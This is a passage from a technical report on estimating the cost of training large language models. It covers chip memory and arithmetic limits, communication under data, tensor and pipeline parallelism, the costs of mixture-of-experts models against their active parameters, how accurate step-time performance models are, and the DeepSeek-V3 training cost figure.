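Lower-precision formats make the imbalance worse because they speed up only the matrix products. The B200's stated 4-bit peak is four times its 16-bit peak, but *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports at most 2.13 times the 16-bit speed for the forward pass, on favourable shapes. Converting the numbers also takes time. According to *FLAMIA* (2026), conventional 8-bit attention training needs two converted copies of each of six operands, because the hardware requires the scaling factors to be arranged differently for different products. Each separate conversion rereads the original operand from memory, and together the conversions can take a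 substantial part of attention time.

Data movement also still slows the small steps outside attention. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) profiled post-training of DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend accelerators and found a long tail of small kernels that spent most of their time loading, storing and rearranging data. Many came from the software splitting the backward passes of position encodings and activation functions into generic steps.

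*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that matrix products took 57–75% of the time on an H200 during prompt processing, which resembles the forward pass of training. This range isn't directly comparable with the 61% from 2020, because it excludes the attention core and covers several kinds of model. Matrix products and attention were limited by arithmetic, while the recurrent steps in Mamba-2 and a linear-attention design stayed memory-bound. Comparing those designs with ordinary attention by FLOPs will therefore tend to make the recurrent designs look faster than they are.

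The limits may shift again with Rubin, NVIDIA's next GPU. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claims that Rubin has up to 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, twice Blackwell's matrix throughput per clock, and two to four times its exponential throughput.

### Traffic between chips

Training on many chips also requires moving data over the links between them. How much data each chip sends depends on how the developers divide the work.

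Under **data parallelism**, every chip holds the whole model and processes its own part of the batch. After the backward pass the chips add up their gradients, usually in two stages. First each chip collects the sum for its own share of the parameters, then it sends that sum to the others. With X chips and 16-bit gradients for N parameters, each chip sends

2 × (X − 1)/X × 2N bytes

In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between a payload and the traffic it causes. Here the payload is 2N bytes, but each chip sends nearly twice that.

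Fully sharded data parallelism also divides the weights and optimizer data among the chips. The chips have to collect the weights once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, so the leading factor of 2 becomes 3.

Under **tensor parallelism**, each matrix is split across Y chips, and the chips exchange activations, the vectors that pass between layers. In each layer, the attention and feed-forward blocks both need one exchange before them and one after. The backward pass repeats all four. For a pass of b tokens through L layers of width d, each chip sends

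8 × (Y − 1)/Y × 2bdL bytes

Under **pipeline parallelism**, each chip holds different layers. A chip in the middle sends the activations forward once and their gradients backward once, for a total of 4bd bytes.

One example is training Llama 3.1 8B on eight H200s in one machine, where each chip can send 450 GB/s. The first results column uses a batch of 65,536 tokens, and the second uses a batch of 8,192, made up of short sequences. The arithmetic row covers the weight matrices and assumes the chips run at peak speed.

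| | 65,536 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per chip | 373 ms | 47 ms |
| Data parallelism | 28 GB, 62 ms | 28 GB, 62 ms |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | 42 GB, 94 ms | 42 GB, 94 ms |
| Tensor parallelism | 120 GB, 267 ms | 15 GB, 33 ms |
| Pipeline parallelism | 1.1 GB, 2.4 ms | 0.13 GB, 0.3 ms |

Gradient traffic doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so data parallelism is cheap with a large batch and expensive with a small one. The exchange can also run during the backward pass, which hides it if that pass lasts long enough. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* derives the condition, which is the roofline again with the link in place of memory:

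tokens per chip > peak FLOP/s / link bandwidth

For these H200s the threshold is about 2,200 tokens. The large batch gives each chip 8,192 and the small one only 1,024.

Tensor parallelism's communication is harder to overlap with arithmetic, because a chip can't start a block until the previous exchange has finished. In the forward pass of this example, the exchanges take slightly longer than the arithmetic (134 ms against 124 ms). Exchanges take less time relative to arithmetic in wider models, because traffic grows in proportion to the width d and arithmetic in proportion to d². Pipeline parallelism sends almost no data, but chips sit idle while they wait for each other, as in DeepSeek's timings.

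SemiAnalysis lists the links between machines at 400 gigabits, or 50 GB, per second for each H200, a ninth of the speed inside a machine. At that speed the tensor exchanges for the large batch would take 2.4 seconds. Data parallelism is slowed less, because the eight chips in a machine can first add up their gradients locally and then each exchange an eighth of the result with other machines. The threshold is then about 2,500 tokens per chip. For a B200 on the same network it rises to 5,600, because the B200 computes faster.

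Once Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run reached 16,384 GPUs, it had only about 1,000 tokens per GPU. That is well below the threshold for a network of this speed, so data parallelism alone would have left the GPUs idle part of the time. EleutherAI describes a typical compromise that uses tensor parallelism inside each machine and pipeline parallelism between machines, and splits optimizer data among the copies of the model. It found that full sharding required too much communication for its hardware at large scales. NVIDIA's GB200 racks have since increased the number of GPUs joined by fast links from eight to 72, which allows tensor parallelism across more GPUs.

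All these volumes are for dense models. Mixture-of-experts models add traffic to route tokens to their experts.

### When the memory is full

Memory capacity limits which of these schemes can be used. With Adam and 16-bit gradients, each parameter takes 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for the gradient and 12 for the optimizer's data. Llama 3.1 8B needs 128 GB for this data, which fits on a 141 GB H200 but leaves only about 12 GB for everything else. An 80 GB H100 can't hold it without sharding.

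The rest has to hold the activations that the backward pass will need. EleutherAI gives formulas for layers of the older, ungated type in 16 bits. Each is a number of bytes for every token, layer and unit of width:

- 34 + 5 × heads × T / d if the chip stores everything
- 34 if it recalculates the attention tables
- 2 if it stores only the input to each layer and recalculates the rest

One sequence of 8,192 tokens would take 380 GB, 37 GB or 2.1 GB in a model with the width, depth and number of heads of Llama 3.1 8B. FlashAttention makes the first case unnecessary. The second still doesn't fit into 12 GB, so a developer who wants plain data parallelism on H200s has two options.

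One option is full recomputation, which leaves room for five sequences at a time but increases the arithmetic by a third. The other is to process at most about 2,800 tokens at a time and add up the gradients over several passes before each update. That is still far above the break-even point for the matrix products, so the smaller passes slow training only slightly, but the longer sequence won't fit unless it is split across several chips.

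Full sharding across the eight chips avoids both. It cuts the fixed data to 16 GB per chip and leaves room for three full sequences without recalculating whole layers, but it requires 50% more traffic between chips. It works poorly with very small passes because the chips normally have to collect the weights again for each pass.

Activations can take up more memory than a whole cluster has. For a 64-layer model of width 8,192 and a batch of 4 million tokens, How To Scale Your Model estimates 84 TB of activations without recomputation, which would fill the memory of about 600 H200s, not counting the weights.

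Recomputing whole layers slows training because arithmetic speed limits most of the work in them. FlashAttention saved time by recomputing the attention table, because reading the stored copy was slower than calculating it again.

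## Do active parameters predict the cost of mixture-of-experts models?

The 6ND rule estimates the training FLOPs of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models well if N counts only the active parameters. But the chips still have to store and update every expert and send each token to the experts that process it. The time this takes depends heavily on the training software, which parameter counts don't describe.

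### Why the arithmetic follows active parameters

An expert needs six training FLOP per weight for every token it receives. If each of D tokens goes to A experts, the experts together receive A × D tokens, however unevenly the router spreads them. Their training FLOP are therefore

6 × A × D × (weights in one expert)

6ND estimates the training FLOPs of a mixture-of-experts model if N includes only the A experts that process each token. N also includes all the weights in the attention matrices and the output head, because they process every token, as in a dense model. The router adds very little. In one configuration that Tao and colleagues list, with a width of 3,584 and four of 128 experts per token, the router has 0.3% as many weights as the four experts.

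The active parameter count depends on whether it includes the embedding. Tao and colleagues' general formula includes it, while Reflection's count for Beam does not. For EngGPT2, that choice alone would change the active count by about 13%.

### How far total and active counts have separated

Tao and colleagues list 20 released models with their developers' own counts. The table shows eight of them.

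| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total / active | Routed experts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 3.6 | 25% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 2024 | 480 billion | 17 billion | 28 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 11 | 6.3% |
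| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 23 | 2.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 24 | 0.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10 | 4.3% |

The ratio of total to active parameters has risen unevenly across the industry. It was already 28 for Arctic in 2024 and is only 10 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The rise is clearer within model families. From DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, total parameters grew 2.4-fold and active parameters grew 1.3-fold. Between the two Qwen models, total parameters grew by 69% while active parameters fell.

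### Costs that follow the total

The eight-expert version of Llama 3.1 8B imagined earlier has 13.7 billion active and 47.5 billion total parameters. The next table compares it with a dense model of 13.7 billion parameters, using the previous section's byte counts for Adam and 16-bit gradients. The gradient row assumes eight chips that each hold a full copy of the model.

| | Dense model | MoE model |
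|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP per token (6ND) | 82 billion | 82 billion |
| Weights, gradients and optimizer data | 219 GB | 760 GB |
| Gradients each chip sends per update | 48 GB | 166 GB |
| Memory traffic of the optimizer update | 384 GB | 1,330 GB |

Every row except the first is 3.5 times larger for the MoE model. Saved checkpoints also grow with total parameters. Tao and colleagues report a checkpoint of 1,863 GiB, or 12 bytes per parameter, for a model with 166.7 billion total and 8.4 billion active parameters. At that rate, a dense model with 8.4 billion parameters would need about 93 GiB.

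Because gradient reduction and the optimizer update can happen once per batch, their cost relative to the arithmetic is roughly proportional to

total parameters / (active parameters × tokens per update)

A large enough batch makes this small even for a very sparse model, unless the software repeats work on all the weights within the batch.

### The same models on two training systems

That repetition slowed Olmo-core, the training library of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), when Tao and colleagues used it for MoE models. The older software, designed for dense models, used full sharding, so in every pass the chips collected the weights of all the experts, including those that few tokens would use. The new software keeps the weights in place for the whole batch and adds up the gradients once at the end. It can also put different experts on different chips (expert parallelism).

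The comparison of the two systems used an eight-layer model on one machine with eight B300 GPUs. Each token used four experts and about 3.2 billion parameters. The first test varied the batch size for a model with 48 experts and 19 billion total parameters. The second raised the number of experts from 8 to 128, which increased the total parameter count from 4.6 billion to 47 billion.

| Software | MFU, batch of 131,000 tokens | MFU, batch of 4.2 million tokens | As experts increase |
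|---|---|---|---|
| Older, full sharding | 26.4% | 29.8% | MFU falls |
| New, all experts on every GPU | 25.2% | 41.4% | Out of memory at 64 experts |
| New, experts divided among the GPUs | – | – | MFU stays near 42–44% |

If active parameters determine the time per token, adding experts shouldn't change it. With expert parallelism, the time changed by no more than about 5% while total parameters grew tenfold. The prediction was wrong for the older software, which also gained little from larger batches because it collected the weights again for each pass. At the largest batch, the older software needed 39% more GPU-hours per token than the new software needed when every GPU held every expert.

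These results are preliminary, with only one run per point. The new software changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. All the MoE runs assigned tokens to experts at random, which spreads the load more evenly than a trained router does.

### Sending tokens to their experts

Expert parallelism moves tokens instead of weights. For each selected expert, a chip sends the token's vector to the chip that holds the expert and gets back a vector of the same length. The backward pass repeats both steps with gradients. If all A selected experts are on other chips, this takes 8Ad bytes per token and layer in a 16-bit format, where d is the model's width. The experts need 18Adf training FLOP per token if they are gated and have an inner width of f, so

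FLOP per byte exchanged = 18Adf / 8Ad = 2.25f

The ratio depends only on each expert's width. Dividing the same active parameters among more, narrower experts leaves the FLOP count unchanged but increases traffic.

The B300s in the Olmo-core study have a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s and links of about 956 GB/s within a machine. At those speeds, the exchange takes 26% as long as the experts' arithmetic when the experts are 4,096 wide, and 68% as long when they are 1,536 wide. The links between machines are slower, nominally 100 GB/s per GPU, and the exchange over them would take 2.4 times as long as the arithmetic even for the wider experts. It therefore helps to keep each group of experts inside one machine.

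Real exchanges also involve rearranging data. Tao and colleagues profiled the forward pass of a layer that used eight of its 128 experts per token. With the conventional method, sending tokens to the experts and combining the results took 5.9 ms, while the experts' matrix products took about 3.6 ms. A third of the 5.9 ms was spent sorting vectors into blocks before and after the transfers. Their replacement, which writes each vector directly to its destination, took 4.7 ms. These are single profiled examples from different machines, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

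In a separate four-GPU test with experts 4,096 wide, the exchange took about 15% of GPU time. Overlapping all of it with other work would have raised throughput by at most 17%. When the software overlapped the exchange for half the tokens with computation for the other half, throughput rose by only 1%. The exchange and the computation slowed each other down, and halving the number of tokens made the matrix products less efficient.

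### More memory traffic for the same FLOP

MoE layers also move more data inside each chip. Tao and colleagues calculate the data movement for a layer that uses four of 64 experts and for a dense feed-forward block with the same FLOP count. They assume even loads and one main-memory transfer per number.

| Data moved in the forward pass | MoE relative to dense |
|---|---|
| Weights | 16 times |
| Inputs | 4 times |
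| Outputs, before combining the experts' results | 4 times |
| Values between the matrix products | Same |

The MoE layer's weight traffic is 64/4 = 16 times the dense block's because the tokens in a batch together use all 64 experts. Each weight is therefore used for a sixteenth as many tokens. With a model width and expert width of 4,096, the MoE layer needs about 5,100 tokens per pass to reach the B200's break-even point of 281 FLOP per byte, while the dense block needs about 300. Ai2's larger runs used 8,192 to 65,536 tokens per GPU per pass, enough to keep most of such a layer's matrix arithmetic above the break-even point. A shortage of memory may force smaller passes, which could fall below it.

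Tao and colleagues measured a similar penalty for small batches. They split one large matrix product into four or eight expert-sized ones with the same total FLOP. The split version ran at 58–65% of the original speed with up to 128 tokens per expert, 94–96% with 256 to 4,096 tokens, and 83–88% above that. At the largest sizes, the chip was running at its power limit.

### Uneven loads

Distributing tokens unevenly among experts doesn't change the FLOP count but can increase training time. Chips whose experts receive fewer tokens finish early and wait for the others. Even on a single chip, concentrating the same number of tokens on fewer experts reduced the median speed of the matrix products from about 96% to 89% of the speed in the balanced case.

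Some software avoids irregular sizes by padding every expert's input to the same size and computing the empty rows too. With 25% spare capacity, the chip executes 25% more FLOP in the experts, which the active parameter count doesn't include. In Ai2's test, padding was still faster for small batches because the regular shapes ran more efficiently. At the largest size, padding took 29% longer than processing only the real rows.

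Random routing hides much of the slowdown from uneven expert loads. In a model with 12.9 billion total parameters and every expert on every GPU, a learned router lowered throughput by about 1% compared with random routing. In a 40.9-billion-parameter model with its experts spread over eight GPUs, the drop was 9%. Published results from random-routing tests can therefore overstate the speed of a real training run.

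### Rates up to 1.2 trillion parameters

Tao and colleagues also tested complete training configurations on up to 512 GPUs. The rates below are for random routing and count only the active model's FLOP. The percentages are relative to the 16-bit peak, even for the last run, which did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | GPUs | Trillion FLOP/s per GPU | MFU |
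|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9 billion | 1.59 billion | 16 | 903 | 40.1% |
| 40.9 billion | 4.29 billion | 128 | 841 | 37.4% |
| 70.2 billion | 7.37 billion | 128 | 853 | 37.9% |
| 137 billion | 7.38 billion | 128 | 843 | 37.5% |
| 296 billion | 15.1 billion | 512 | 768 | 34.1% |
| 1.2 trillion | 58.4 billion | 512 | 858 | 38.1% |

The two models with about 7.4 billion active parameters ran at almost the same speed, although one has nearly twice as many total parameters. This suggests that good software can keep extra experts from slowing training much, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the runs used different batch sizes and different ways of splitting the models across GPUs.

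The rates are also the best that Ai2 observed. For a 104-billion-parameter model, three launches with identical settings reached 855, 781 and 740 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, a spread larger than most of the differences in the table. Tao and colleagues suspected problems in the computing environment but didn't find the cause. They also ran a 2.38-trillion-parameter model at 689 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, but only for nine steps, before its speed had settled.

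The 1.2-trillion-parameter run needed activation recomputation to fit in memory. Storing many inactive experts can therefore slow a run by using up memory that activations need. In a matched four-GPU test on a smaller model, recomputing every layer cut peak memory from 103 to 77 GiB and throughput from 54,680 to 43,220 tokens per second per GPU, so the same model FLOP took 26.5% more GPU-hours. Part of the added time came from sending the tokens to their experts again.

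### From fewer FLOP to fewer GPU-hours

Developers accept these costs because an MoE model may need fewer FLOP than a dense one to reach the same quality. Tao and colleagues express the trade-off as a product of two ratios:

MoE GPU-hours / dense GPU-hours = (MoE FLOP / dense FLOP) × (dense throughput / MoE throughput)

Throughput here means model FLOP per GPU-hour. The MoE model saves GPU-hours only if the ratio of its throughput to the dense model's is higher than the ratio of its required FLOP to the dense model's.

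They illustrate this with invented loss curves in which the MoE model needs half as many FLOP as the dense model to reach the target loss. The MoE model reaches that loss only 1.08 times as fast as the dense model with inefficient software, and 1.67 times as fast with optimised software. These numbers are assumptions, not results from Olmo-core.

Scaling studies provide evidence for the FLOP ratio. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites large case studies in which MoE models matched or beat dense ones with similar or less active computation. Tao and colleagues cite fitted laws that predict a lower loss for well-chosen MoE models at equal training FLOP, and a growing advantage at larger budgets. To explain its chart of savings, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the example of a 40% saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, which means that an MoE model needs only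 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the best dense model. With that saving, the MoE model would need fewer GPU-hours as long as its throughput stayed above 60% of the dense model's.

In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) studied how sparse an MoE model should be. They fitted a scaling law to about 150 training runs with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters. At a fixed FLOP count, the predicted loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to about 98% inactive parameters, the limit of their data. They don't claim the trend continues beyond that limit.

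Studies define sparsity differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Sarkar and colleagues measure the share of parameters that are unused for each token, while *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) measures the share of experts that are unused. Llama 4 Maverick is 95.8% sparse by the first definition and 99.2% by the second. Conclusions also depend on what a study holds fixed. According to Sarkar and colleagues, *Parameters vs FLOPs* found that the best level of sparsity falls as the training budget grows if the total parameter count is fixed.

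The active FLOP count doesn't determine quality by itself. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied how FLOPs were split between experts and attention while holding total training FLOPs and sparsity fixed. The loss had a clear minimum at one ratio, and that ratio shifted as the compute budget grew.

### When active FLOP rank designs correctly

The designs with the lowest loss per FLOP can be the slowest to train. Sarkar and colleagues used a performance model to estimate training times on 512 B200 GPUs. The sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one, and the design with the narrowest experts took 2.66 times as long as the one with the widest. In a smaller example, with 32 GPUs for five days, a design with intermediate sparsity had the lowest predicted loss. Its loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design, which could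 process fewer tokens in that time.

They also trained four models on real hardware, all with the same layout across GPUs. The paper gives each model's measured MFU relative to the fastest. Dividing active parameters by this relative MFU gives the relative GPU time per token in the last column of the table, scaled so that the 7.3-billion model is 1.

| Active parameters | Total parameters | Relative FLOP per token (6N) | Relative MFU | Relative GPU time per token |
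|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 billion | 126 billion | 0.77 | 0.69 | 1.11 |
| 7.3 billion | 66 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8.5 billion | 66 billion | 1.16 | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| 8.5 billion | 250 billion | 1.16 | 0.84 | 1.39 |

Active parameter counts rank the first two models in the wrong order. The 5.6-billion model needs 23% fewer FLOP per token than the 7.3-billion one but takes 11% more GPU time. It has four times as many experts, and each is a much smaller fraction of a standard feed-forward block. The last two models have the same number of active parameters and equally fine-grained experts. One has nearly four times as many total parameters as the other but takes only 8% more GPU time, so the total count alone would also be a poor guide to the difference in GPU time between the first two.

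The ranking by loss also changed, though less clearly. Over much of the training, the 5.6-billion-parameter model reached a given loss with fewer FLOP than the model with 250 billion total parameters. When Sarkar and colleagues adjusted for measured speed, the larger model overtook the smaller one much earlier. The curves were close together, and the researchers describe the result as early validation.

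Active FLOP should rank MoE designs correctly by training time when their experts are similarly wide, each expert receives at least a few hundred tokens per pass, tokens stay within the fast links of one machine, and the software doesn't collect every expert's weights for each pass. The ranking becomes unreliable when one design has much narrower experts, spreads them across machines, or needs recomputation that the other doesn't. In the measured cases above, such differences changed the time per FLOP by roughly 10% to 45%, so a design with 20% fewer active FLOP could easily be slower.

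Comparisons between developers are less reliable still, as the 2.5-fold gap in utilisation between DeepSeek-V3 and Beam showed.

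## Do detailed performance models predict better?

Detailed performance models replace the single utilisation figure with separate estimates of the time spent on calculation, data transfer and waiting, which add up to the time for one training step. Their published errors are mostly below 10%, and some are below 1%. But most of them rely on timings from the machine whose speed they predict, so part of their accuracy comes from measurement.

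### The terms of a step time

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, write the time for a step as a sum:

step time = computation + tensor-parallel traffic + pipeline traffic + data-parallel traffic + idle time

The computation term is again FLOP divided by peak speed and utilisation. The three traffic terms are data volumes divided by measured bandwidths. Idle time arises because a pipeline processes each batch in pieces, called micro-batches. Later stages wait for the first micro-batch to reach them, and stages that finish early wait for the rest. With p stages and m micro-batches, the idle share of the step is about

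(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

Four stages are therefore idle for 27% of the step with 8 micro-batches and 9% with 32.

Utilisation here covers only the time the chip spends calculating, so it is more stable than utilisation over a whole run. Li and colleagues found roughly the same value on one GPU as on 16, 32 and 64 when each GPU held about 2.4 billion parameters and the micro-batch size stayed the same. A planner could therefore measure it on a single GPU.

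Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Fine-Grained GPU Performance Modeling for Distributed Deep Learning of LLM*, break the computation down further. They time each kind of operator (matrix products, norms, exchanges between chips and so on) at many sizes on the target machine, and fit regression models to estimate the sizes in between. The step time is then

(m − 1 + p) × (slowest forward stage + slowest backward stage) + first stage's gradient exchange + slowest optimizer update

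Only the first stage's gradient exchange counts, because the other stages exchange their gradients while earlier stages are still calculating.

### One step with numbers

*MoFa* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives each term for projected training steps of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 64 accelerators, at two batch sizes and a sequence length of 8,192 tokens. The traffic rows include only the time that doesn't overlap with calculation.

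| Term | 16 sequences | 64 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 17.40 s | 63.59 s |
| Tensor-parallel traffic | 0.50 s | 1.83 s |
| Pipeline traffic | 2.72 s | 2.72 s |
| Data-parallel traffic | 0.00 s | 0.00 s |
| Optimizer update | 2.25 s | 2.25 s |
| **Step time** | **22.86 s** | **70.40 s** |

There is no data-parallel traffic because the 64 accelerators hold only one copy of the model. The optimizer update is slow because it runs on the host machines' processors, which saves accelerator memory.

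The larger batch needs four times the FLOP but takes only 3.1 times as long, since pipeline traffic and the optimizer update take the same time for both. Part of the time in the computation row also seems to be fixed. The smaller batch has 8 micro-batches and the larger has 32, so each of the extra 24 adds 1.92 seconds of computation. At that rate, 8 micro-batches would take 15.4 seconds, which is 2.0 seconds less than the smaller batch's computation time. The difference is probably mostly idle time.

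At the accelerators' stated peak of 1,024 trillion FLOP/s, the 6ND operations for the smaller batch would take 4.9 seconds. Utilisation is therefore 21% for the smaller batch and 28% for the larger one, even though the model and chips are the same.

### Published errors

Two studies test predictions on larger clusters. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (Raina, Razaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the chip maker AMD that times one layer of each kind on one to eight GPUs, then calculates the pipeline schedule and the traffic between machines. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (Jia, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents PrismLLM, which instead runs the real training program. It executes a few GPUs' share of the job at a time and replays recorded traffic in place of the other GPUs.

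| Study | Test runs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 7 to 20 billion parameters, 16–128 A100s | 4.98% on average |
| Zhang | Same models, 16–128 GH200s | 9.38% on average |
| Li | GPT models, 1.5 to 145 billion parameters, up to 64 GPUs | about 5% |
| Li | MoE model, 1.3 billion parameters | 8–10% |
| Zhao | Llama 2 70B, 128–1,024 accelerators | 0.4–2.4% |
| Zhao | Llama 3 405B on 64, DeepSeek-V3 on 128 | 1.3% and 2.3% |
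| Raina | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mixtral 8×22B, 32–64 GPUs | 1.6–8.9% |
| Raina | Qwen3-235B on 256 GPUs, DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 | 1.9% and 4.7% |
| Jia | MoE models, 235 billion to 1 trillion parameters, 512–2,048 GPUs | 0.58% on average |

These errors don't all measure the same thing. Li and colleagues report about 95% accuracy for separate parts of the training step, such as computation time and the share of time spent idle, rather than for the whole step. Most of their tests used only two copies of the model, so they provide little evidence about data-parallel traffic at scale.

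Zhang and colleagues compared their predictions with the fastest batch in each run. Using the fastest batch instead of the average made little difference on the A100 system, where the average batch was less than 1% slower. On the GH200 system, the average batch was 5% to 108% slower, and measuring against it raises the mean prediction error from 9% to about 32%.

All five GH200 predictions were also too low. Zhang and colleagues call them a "conservative upper-bound estimate", but planners who underestimate the time will reserve too few GPU-hours.

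### The same runs with a fixed utilisation

The study by Zhang and colleagues gives enough detail to test a simple FLOP estimate on the same ten runs. The next table shows estimates from the 6ND rule, using Epoch AI's suggested utilisation of 30%, nominal model sizes and 16-bit peak speeds. It compares both methods with the fastest batch. The layout column gives the number of pipeline stages, GPUs that share each matrix, and copies of the model, in that order.

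| Model | Layout | A100, fixed 30% | A100, operator model | GH200, fixed 30% | GH200, operator model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-20B | 4 × 4 × 8 | −39% | −8.8% | −54% | −9.2% |
| GPT-20B | 4 × 8 × 4 | −88% | +3.9% | −78% | −15.2% |
| GPT-20B | 8 × 4 × 4 | −43% | −5.9% | −74% | −8.4% |
| LLaMA-13B | 4 × 8 × 2 | −93% | −5.0% | −84% | −9.0% |
| Llemma-7B | 4 × 2 × 2 | −23% | +1.3% | −54% | −5.2% |
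| **Average size of error** | | **57%** | **5.0%** | **69%** | **9.4%** |

A better fixed utilisation value would not solve this, because actual utilisation ranged from 2% to 23% on the A100 system and from 5% to 14% on the GH200 system. Even values chosen with hindsight to minimise the largest error are wrong by up to 83% on the A100 system and 49% on the GH200 system.

The second and third rows show why. Both runs train the same model on the same number of tokens per step with 128 GPUs, so their FLOP counts are identical. On the A100 system, one took 42.5 seconds per step and the other 9.2. The slower layout splits each matrix across eight GPUs, but each machine has only four, so the exchanges within every layer cross the slower network between machines. The operator model predicted 44.2 and 8.7 seconds.

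This is a hard test of the FLOP estimate, since a developer would normally avoid such a slow layout. Zhao and colleagues' test with Llama 2 70B is much easier. They split the model the same way throughout and increased the batch in proportion to the number of accelerators. A measured step took 27.94 seconds on 128 accelerators and 29.52 seconds on 1,024. Using the smaller run's step time as the prediction would have given an error of 5.4%, compared with 2.4% for their model. A detailed model is therefore most useful when a planner wants to change the layout or batch size, and less useful when scaling up a setup that already works.

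### Timings or data sheets?

Calculon, a performance model from 2023, predicts step times from hardware specifications without timing any operators. In *LM-SimBench*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared it with vTrain, which uses measured operator times, on six configurations of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The average error was 8.88% for Calculon and 1.86% for vTrain. Both correctly identified the fastest configuration.

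Measured inputs help only if they cover the right cases. In a separate test on eight configurations, vTrain's error was 11.77% when its timings came from six configurations that varied only part of the layout, and 2.08% when they came from ten configurations that varied more.

Raina and colleagues found a larger gap on AMD chips. For two runs of Llama 3.1 70B on 64 GPUs, their tool had an average error of 6.6%, against 28.9% for Calculon. Calculon overestimated the speed of the 8-bit run by 16.2% and underestimated that of the 16-bit run by 41.6%. The 8-bit run was 1.5 times as fast as the 16-bit run, but Calculon's predictions put it at 2.9 times, which could mislead someone choosing between the formats. Raina and colleagues also reproduced Calculon's published A100 results with an average error of 3.65%, so a calculated model can work well on hardware that suits its assumptions.

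Measured operator times also can't make up for terms missing from a model. SimAI, another simulator, uses measured times, but its error averaged 77.2% on MoE runs in tests by Jia and colleagues, who were promoting a competing system. They attribute the error to SimAI leaving out pipeline idle time and steps in routing tokens to experts.

Raina and colleagues also tested their tool's rankings by comparing projected and measured speeds for 23 configurations of three MoE models. The tool correctly identified the fastest configuration for each model, although one speed projection was 31% too low.

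### New chips and larger clusters

Nobody can time operators on a chip that doesn't exist yet. AMD's tool has a mode for this case that calculates everything instead of measuring, but the tool's errors in the table of published results come from the mode that uses measurements.

Timings from one chip only partly substitute for timings from another. Dong and colleagues ran the same configurations of two small models on Huawei's Ascend accelerators and NVIDIA's V100s. The rank correlation between the two sets of step times was 0.72 for one model and 0.66 for the other, where 1 means the same order. Compared with the fastest V100 configuration, the fastest Ascend configuration would have added no time on the V100s for the first model and 6.9% for the second.

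There is less evidence that detailed models are accurate on thousands of GPUs than on hundreds. Zhao and colleagues' prediction error for Llama 2 70B grew from 0.4% on 128 accelerators to 2.4% on 1,024. They measure bandwidth on small clusters and reduce it by an empirical factor for large ones. The AMD tool ignores competition for the network, although its 4.7% error on 1,024 GPUs suggests that this omission wasn't a serious problem there. PrismLLM's largest comparison with a real run used 2,048 GPUs. It has also emulated 8,192 GPUs, but that test measured the resources the emulation needed, not its accuracy.

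### Uneven experts and failures

Most predictions for MoE models assume that every expert receives the same number of tokens. Raina and colleagues tested this assumption by giving the busiest experts up to four times the average load. Errors reached 53–71%, depending on the model. Basing the calculation on the busiest device brought the errors below 10%.

Normal training is much closer to balanced. In a trained DeepSeek-V3 model with its experts spread over eight devices, the busiest device in a typical layer had 1.38 times the average load. But different devices were busiest in different layers, so over a whole step the busiest device had only 1.05 times the average. If the devices don't have to wait for each other at every layer, the step time depends on the smaller figure.

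Slow machines are harder to account for in advance. Jia and colleagues included degraded machines in some of their full-scale runs, and PrismLLM still predicted step times with an average error of 0.65%. But they had first measured every operation in those runs and given PrismLLM the times. The test shows that PrismLLM can calculate how known delays spread through a cluster, which is easier than predicting how many machines will be slow.

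Step times also exclude the time lost to failures. Zhao and colleagues add a formula for the share of a run spent on productive training, based on the failure rate per machine, the repair time, and the time spent saving and repeating work. They don't check the formula against a real run, and its result depends heavily on the repair time. Their cluster data imply an average repair time of about four minutes per failure, compared with about an hour during Beam's pretraining.

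## Which parts of the training bill does the count miss?

Even an exact forecast of step time gives only the GPU-hours of one run. The bill also depends on the price per GPU-hour and on everything the developers run before and after pretraining. Price differences alone can change the total severalfold, and in several recent projects the final runs made up less than a quarter of the computing bill.

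### One run at nine prices

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gets its widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H800. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million, extending the context for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000. The report says the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments (which change one part of a design to measure its effect) on architectures, algorithms and data.

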